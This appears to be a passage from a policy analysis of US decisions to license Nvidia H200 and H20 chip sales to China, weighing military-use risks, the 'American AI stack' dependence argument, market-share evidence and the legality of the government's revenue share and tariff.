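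Earlier estimates were higher. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, put the increase at more than 250% if Nvidia sold 890,000 chips, its estimate of the most the January rule would allow. The later estimate assumes almost the same number of chips, so the difference comes from IAPS's much lower forecast of what China would have without them. McGuire said that selling three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, but BIS approved less than a third of that number.

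The chips would matter a great deal to China but would not bring its supply close to America's. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, and about 13 times the total of Huawei's output and the approved H200s. These ratios somewhat overstate the American lead because Nvidia sells worldwide. Only a small fraction of the approved chips have been delivered, so the effect so far is probably closer to the table's first row.

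Dave McCormick, a Republican sponsor of Ricketts's bill, had trouble seeing why the administration would help China. He had heard that sales would slow China's efforts to develop its own chips, but thought it "more likely that it would accelerate them", as Griffing quotes him in *‘I’m Concerned’: Republican Senator Breaks With Trump Sending NVIDIA Chips to China*. He said he was open to persuasion. The numbers support his view on China's supply of compute over the next year or two, regardless of how a ban might help Huawei later.

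### How civilian chips could serve the military

The Chinese military can benefit from an H200 without owning it, by renting time in a company's data centre, adapting a model that a company has trained, or giving a research contract to a university. Data-centre chips are too large and use too much power to fly in a drone. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* recounts that Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia processors in Russian weapons in 2026, but those were small Jetson modules, which the H20 and H200 decisions did not cover. An H200 is more useful for running simulations, analysing intelligence or training a model that later runs on a smaller chip.

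There is good evidence that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants these chips. The PLA has been "openly seeking" Nvidia chips since 2019, according to a New York Times report cited by Talking Points Memo. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that China was trying to evade export controls as part of a drive for "intelligentised warfare". The PLA uses that term for putting AI into weapons, command systems and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

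Procurement records show that institutions close to the PLA have obtained some of these chips. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, since 2001. In January its cybersecurity school had also rented two servers with eight H200s each to train and adjust AI models. Another of its institutes bought computing time on at least 24 older Nvidia chips to simulate structures and fluid dynamics.

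These purchases are small, and the two H200s went to the university's management school. None of the records describes a weapon. They are also weak evidence about the H200 decision, because the January rentals came months before anyone reported a licensed delivery. The rented chips must have reached the university's suppliers some other way, and those in the October purchase may have too. But the records do show that a blacklisted university could get American compute from little-known Chinese suppliers without dealing with Nvidia. Baptista reviewed 26 Chinese records from 2026 and found other universities and research institutes doing the same, several with close links to the defence industry.

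### What the Pentagon's list proves

The Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies includes approved buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent. It covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, and companies that the Pentagon thinks contribute to China's defence industry through Military-Civil Fusion. A listing therefore shows that American defence officials see a link to China's military or defence industry, but it doesn't show that the company would give the PLA access to a particular chip. It also doesn't ban exports to the company, whereas being on the Entity List can.

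The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so BIS could not have taken those listings into account. But the Pentagon was treating these companies as military contributors within months of the Commerce Department approving them as customers.

### Where allies went further than Ricketts

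Ricketts's allies made stronger predictions about the military effects. Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia during Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" in fields from nuclear weapons to autonomous drones, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Andy Kim, another sponsor of the SAFE Chips Act, warned that adversaries would use such chips "against us". Jeanne Shaheen said selling them would be "tantamount to surrendering" an American advantage. Tom Cotton wrote in November 2026 that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access.

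Eight Democratic senators, among them Coons, Shaheen and Kim, called Trump's decision a "colossal economic and national security failure" that would make Chinese weapons more lethal and help China launch cyberattacks on American businesses and infrastructure (the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*). A few days later, Warren, Kim and five other Democrats wrote to Lutnick about "the appearance of corruption", citing Huang's personal lobbying and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom. At the December 2026 hearing, Warren said that Huang's friends in the administration stood to make money from the sales, according to Hendrix. Ricketts attacked Huang's honesty at the same hearing but has not publicly made these charges against the administration.

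The Democrats' letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) also quoted the Justice Department, which had called the H200s and other chips in its December 2025 smuggling case "integral to modern military applications". That statement makes the concern harder for the administration to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that the PLA depends on the chips.

### The replies

Jensen Huang has called worries about military use overblown, and he used to say confidently that China was not training weapons with American chips. When House lawmakers questioned him on 1 December 2026, he gave no such assurance and mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. His earlier confidence is hard to justify, since Nvidia can't see how most of its chips are used once they have been resold.

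A better reply is that China already has enough chips for its army. One percent of Huawei's 2026 output would equal 8,800 H100s, nearly 500 times the 18 H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought or rented. The Chinese government could easily reserve that many for military work. An American ban therefore can't deny the PLA useful AI compute, but it can restrict the civilian companies whose models and engineers the PLA might use, since those companies need far more chips.

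The administration relies on the licence conditions, which forbid military use and require Chinese buyers to screen their customers. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", AsiaOne reported. Brian Mast called the screening rules "significant" in January. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, objected that the rules depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their customers. IAPS concluded that no one could feasibly control who used the chips or for what purpose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with the sales, though no court has ruled on that claim.

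Even a buyer that complied with every licence condition could help the PLA indirectly. If Tencent runs its games and advertising on H200s, it needs fewer Huawei chips, and the government can send those chips, which the conditions don't cover, to military laboratories.

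## The dispute over market share, revenue and the "American AI stack"

The main argument for the sales is commercial. Supporters think that China will get AI chips from somewhere, and that the United States is better off if China gets them from an American company.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang has argued for years that selling chips to China helps the United States. On an earnings call in 2025, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In his view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow strong enough to compete with Nvidia everywhere else. He repeated the argument to House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, writing that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

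Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter in July 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. He told CNBC that China would get only the fourth-best American chip. He thought China could build its own chips, so the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*.

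Lutnick's rule fits the H200 better than the H20, the chip he was defending, since Huawei's best chip already had far more processing performance than the H20. The rule also sets no fixed limit on chip performance, because staying one step ahead of Huawei means selling China stronger chips as Huawei improves. By August 2025 Huang was calling Blackwell sales there "a real possibility", as Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*.

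The "stack" is the set of technologies that an AI service needs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that its three main components are chips, algorithms and applications, according to the Office of Senator Budd. He wanted American chips in place around the world before China could supply its own, MeriTalk reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, equated winning the AI race with worldwide adoption of the American stack.

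Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a narrower claim in November 2026. He told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and saw no need for more limits on older Nvidia chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Someone could agree with him about the restrictions without believing that sales make China dependent.

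### How sales are supposed to create dependence

Developers program Nvidia's chips through its software platform, CUDA. They rely on CUDA libraries and debugging tools built up over years, and on engineers who know them. A company that switches to Huawei chips has to rewrite or retune much of the code that makes its models run fast, then find the new bugs.

Suppose switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's costs a company $50 million and saves it $10 million a year. The company would take five years to recover the cost, so it will probably stay with Nvidia. A ban forces it to spend the $50 million anyway. If the ban later ends, the company already has working code for Huawei's chips, and Nvidia has to win it back on price and quality alone. This is the best reason to think a ban could do lasting commercial damage.

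Huang also pointed out in August 2025 that many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. If Chinese developers tune those models for Nvidia's chips, users in other countries have a reason to buy those chips too. But developers who want foreign users will probably support Nvidia's chips anyway, because those users already own them.

Castro welcomed the July 2025 decision on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Allowing Nvidia’s H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*. He argued that restrictions give up market share to rivals like Huawei and weaken the "innovation engine", because American companies reinvest sales revenue in research.

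Nvidia's accounts give little support to this part of the argument. In the quarter to July 2025, it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers and still earned $26.4 billion in profit on $46.7 billion of revenue. Five quarters later, its revenue had more than doubled, with very little of it from licensed sales to China. Capturing the whole $50 billion Chinese market that Huang described would have added about 11% to annual sales at that pace, or somewhat more if the market has grown since. Ricketts had said that his bill would let American chip companies "continue to rapidly innovate", according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts. Nvidia's growth without much Chinese revenue supports him so far.

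A sale to China also adds revenue only if Nvidia could not have sold the same capacity to someone else. At the December 2026 hearing, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed when American companies were clamouring for chips. Huang answered that America "doesn't represent 100% of the world's computing market" (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Decoding Fox News, 2026). That explains why Nvidia has foreign customers, but not why it supplied Megaspeed during a shortage.

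### Whether China belongs among the customers

Ricketts agrees with much of this. In May 2025 he said the United States must prevent China "from capturing the world market" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts). According to the release for his SAFE Chips Act, American economic security requires winning the race to deploy "our full AI tech stack around the world". Huang (2026) opened his list of principles at the hearing with nearly the same idea, writing in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the country is best served when "the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

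Ricketts and Huang disagree about whether China should be part of the world that runs on the American AI stack. Ricketts made the sellers' argument himself when he opposed Biden's limits on chip sales to friendly countries, so Huang could fairly ask why it doesn't also apply to China.

One good answer is that selling H200s to Alibaba and Tencent exports only the chip layer of the American stack. A data centre in a friendly country may also run American models and cloud services, but Alibaba and Tencent use the chips to strengthen their own, which then compete with American ones abroad. A second good answer is that the Chinese government can overrule its companies' preferences, however attached their engineers are to CUDA.

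Much of the public argument runs together three kinds of business:

| Business | Case for it | Case against it | Ricketts's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to buyers in China | Keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software | Gives China compute that Washington cannot take back | His bill would ban the H200 and anything stronger |
| Selling chips to other countries | Puts the American stack there before Huawei arrives | Buyers may divert the chips to China | In favour, with security checks on frontier training technology |
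| Renting compute abroad to Chinese companies | Keeps them on Nvidia's software, and the owner can cut them off | Helps them train better models | His bill does not cover it |

The administration has a separate programme for third countries, the American AI Exports Program. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025, and it asks companies to form consortia that sell data centres, chips, models and applications as one package, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The programme could succeed without any H200 sales to China. Some critics are warier than Ricketts about third countries. In March 2026 Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked Lutnick to pause all licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or Southeast Asia. They argued that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances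 from executives who have a financial stake", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

The dependence argument is strongest for rentals. A Chinese developer who rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia uses CUDA just as much as one who owns the chip, and the data centre can end the contract. The historian Chris Miller told senators in late 2025 that once a chip crosses into China, "we have no further control", MeriTalk reported. But in November 2026 the administration restricted rentals and left H200 sales alone. It could defend that choice by arguing that rentals gave Chinese companies access to newer chips than they could lawfully buy.

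Control over rentals is also weaker in practice than in theory. Mollman and Feldman report that when Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military, Huang said that knowing who the end users were was a real problem because "they're not my customers". According to Hendrix's transcript, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Chinese developers' remote use of advanced chips in Southeast Asia "cannot be tolerated" and that the AI race was "not simply about market share".

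### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The H20 was the first real test of the sellers' argument. In August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the chip could bring in as much as $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It brought in about $50 million.

Chinese officials had been pushing companies, especially those affiliated with the government, to stop buying the chips. They asked whether the chips were a security risk, after Americans had discussed building in back doors and kill switches to fight smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. Beijing had other ways to apply pressure, including an antitrust investigation of Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

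The episode favours the critics, because American permission could not reopen a market that Beijing wanted to close. But it also lends some support to the sellers' theory, since Chinese officials would have had less reason to discourage purchases if they did not believe China could become dependent on Nvidia. Lutnick had also said on television that addiction was the aim, which gave them good reason to prevent it.

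Days before Trump approved the H200, Huang said he was unsure whether China would accept that chip either, Asianet Newsable reported. Beijing's reported policy of allowing some H200s for training but preferring Chinese chips for inference supports the critics more clearly. China could gain compute for training, the work its own chips do worst, without becoming very dependent on American chips, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

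Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was describing direct sales, so the figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies already owned, rented abroad or bought from smugglers. Customers billed in China accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's revenue from all products in the quarter to July 2025, down from about 12% a year earlier. Even in the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales were only about a fifth of the $12.5 billion a quarter implied by Huang's figure of $50 billion a year for the Chinese market.

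Nvidia's fall in market share in China doesn't by itself support either side, because American controls started it and Chinese policy later caused much of it. Huang may be right that the early controls provoked Beijing into seeking independence from American chips. That is an argument against the decisions of 2022, but it doesn't show that selling H200s three years later could undo their effects.

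The large Chinese orders for Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 card are better evidence for the sellers, though Beijing could still block the deliveries. The orders suggest that many engineers still prefer Nvidia's software to Huawei's, even on limited hardware. Huang had said the previous December that Nvidia could not degrade its chips to sell to China (Reilly, 2025, *Nvidia’s Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators*). The orders suggest he was too pessimistic, but they also weaken the case for selling the H200. If a much weaker product can keep Chinese developers on CUDA, the United States doesn't need to sell them a strong training chip for that purpose.

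### Whether bans speed up Huawei

Chinese companies have been adapting their software to domestic chips, as Huang predicted. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, a model with a feature that improves its performance on Chinese-made chips. A week later shares in the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon rose 15.7% in a day and became the most expensive in China.

Both events came after Washington had agreed to reopen H20 sales, so they are weak evidence that lifting a ban slows the move to domestic chips. But they don't do much to refute Huang's argument either, because DeepSeek must have started its work earlier, and no company would depend entirely on a licence that Washington had already withdrawn once. Uncertainty about American policy probably pushes Chinese developers towards Huawei almost as much as a ban does.

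A ban can speed up Huawei's hardware development only if Huawei lacks customers or money. It doesn't seem to lack customers, since Alibaba and Tencent are short of advanced chips, according to Feith (2026). Huawei's output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, and another buyer does little to increase that supply. Over five or ten years, the extra revenue could help Chinese suppliers solve the memory problem, so Huang's claim is more plausible over that period than over the next two years.

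Ricketts's MATCH Act addresses this long-run risk, whether or not he intended it to. If a chip ban sends more money to Chinese chipmakers, controls on equipment limit what they can buy with it. ABC News reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead.

Selling H200s to China could even help Huawei abroad. While Chinese buyers are short of chips, each H200 they install frees some Huawei capacity for export to the countries that Ricketts and the administration both want to adopt the American stack. There is no good evidence yet on how large this effect would be.

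### The government's share of the revenue

The administration also asked for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308 chip. Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that sell sensitive technology. But Kress told investors in August 2025 that the government had stated only an "expectation" of payment and had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement", according to Gordon.

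Fifteen percent of the following quarter's H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million. The 25% charge on the H200 has a firmer legal form, because the government collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. It would raise up to $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, less than the federal government spends in an hour.

In a September 2025 letter, Democrats argued that the 15% share was unlawful on two grounds (Office of Representative Linda Sánchez, 2025). The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

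The constitutional objection to the revenue share is strong. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and did not match the services the exporter used. A percentage of revenue has the same defect. The government's best defence would be that Nvidia agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory, but Nvidia needed the licences and had little choice. As the company that pays, Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it wanted the deal. It did warn investors that a revenue share might expose it to litigation.

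The H200 tariff avoids the most obvious version of this problem because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. A challenger could still argue that it is effectively an export tax, since the chips only pass through the United States on their way to China. The Sánchez letter predates the tariff and does not settle that question.

Other critics concentrated on security. In August 2025 six Senate Democrats, including Coons and Shaheen, wrote that letting companies pay to sell sensitive technology to an adversary "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws", according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. Giving the Treasury 15% doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and there is no security reason to charge for a safe one. Payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Coons (2026) objected on economic grounds too, writing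 in May that H200 sales were a serious risk to "our national security and economic leadership".

Trump responded in 2025 that the H20 was obsolete. For the H200, the administration points to the conditions it places on sales. A BIS spokesperson said in November 2026 that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, Broadband Breakfast reported. On this view, the conditions address the security risk and the money is an added benefit. This position is coherent, but its security case depends entirely on conditions that BIS has trouble enforcing inside China.

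The 25% charge also works against the aim of getting Chinese developers addicted to American chips. A government that cared mainly about that aim would want the chips to be cheap. Chinese buyers may bear part of the cost, since they have few good substitutes, but the charge makes American chips less attractive than they would otherwise be beside Huawei's. Nvidia itself warned in 2025 that a revenue share could "benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements".

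Ricketts has no recorded view on either charge, though his bill would end the H200 payments by ending the licences.
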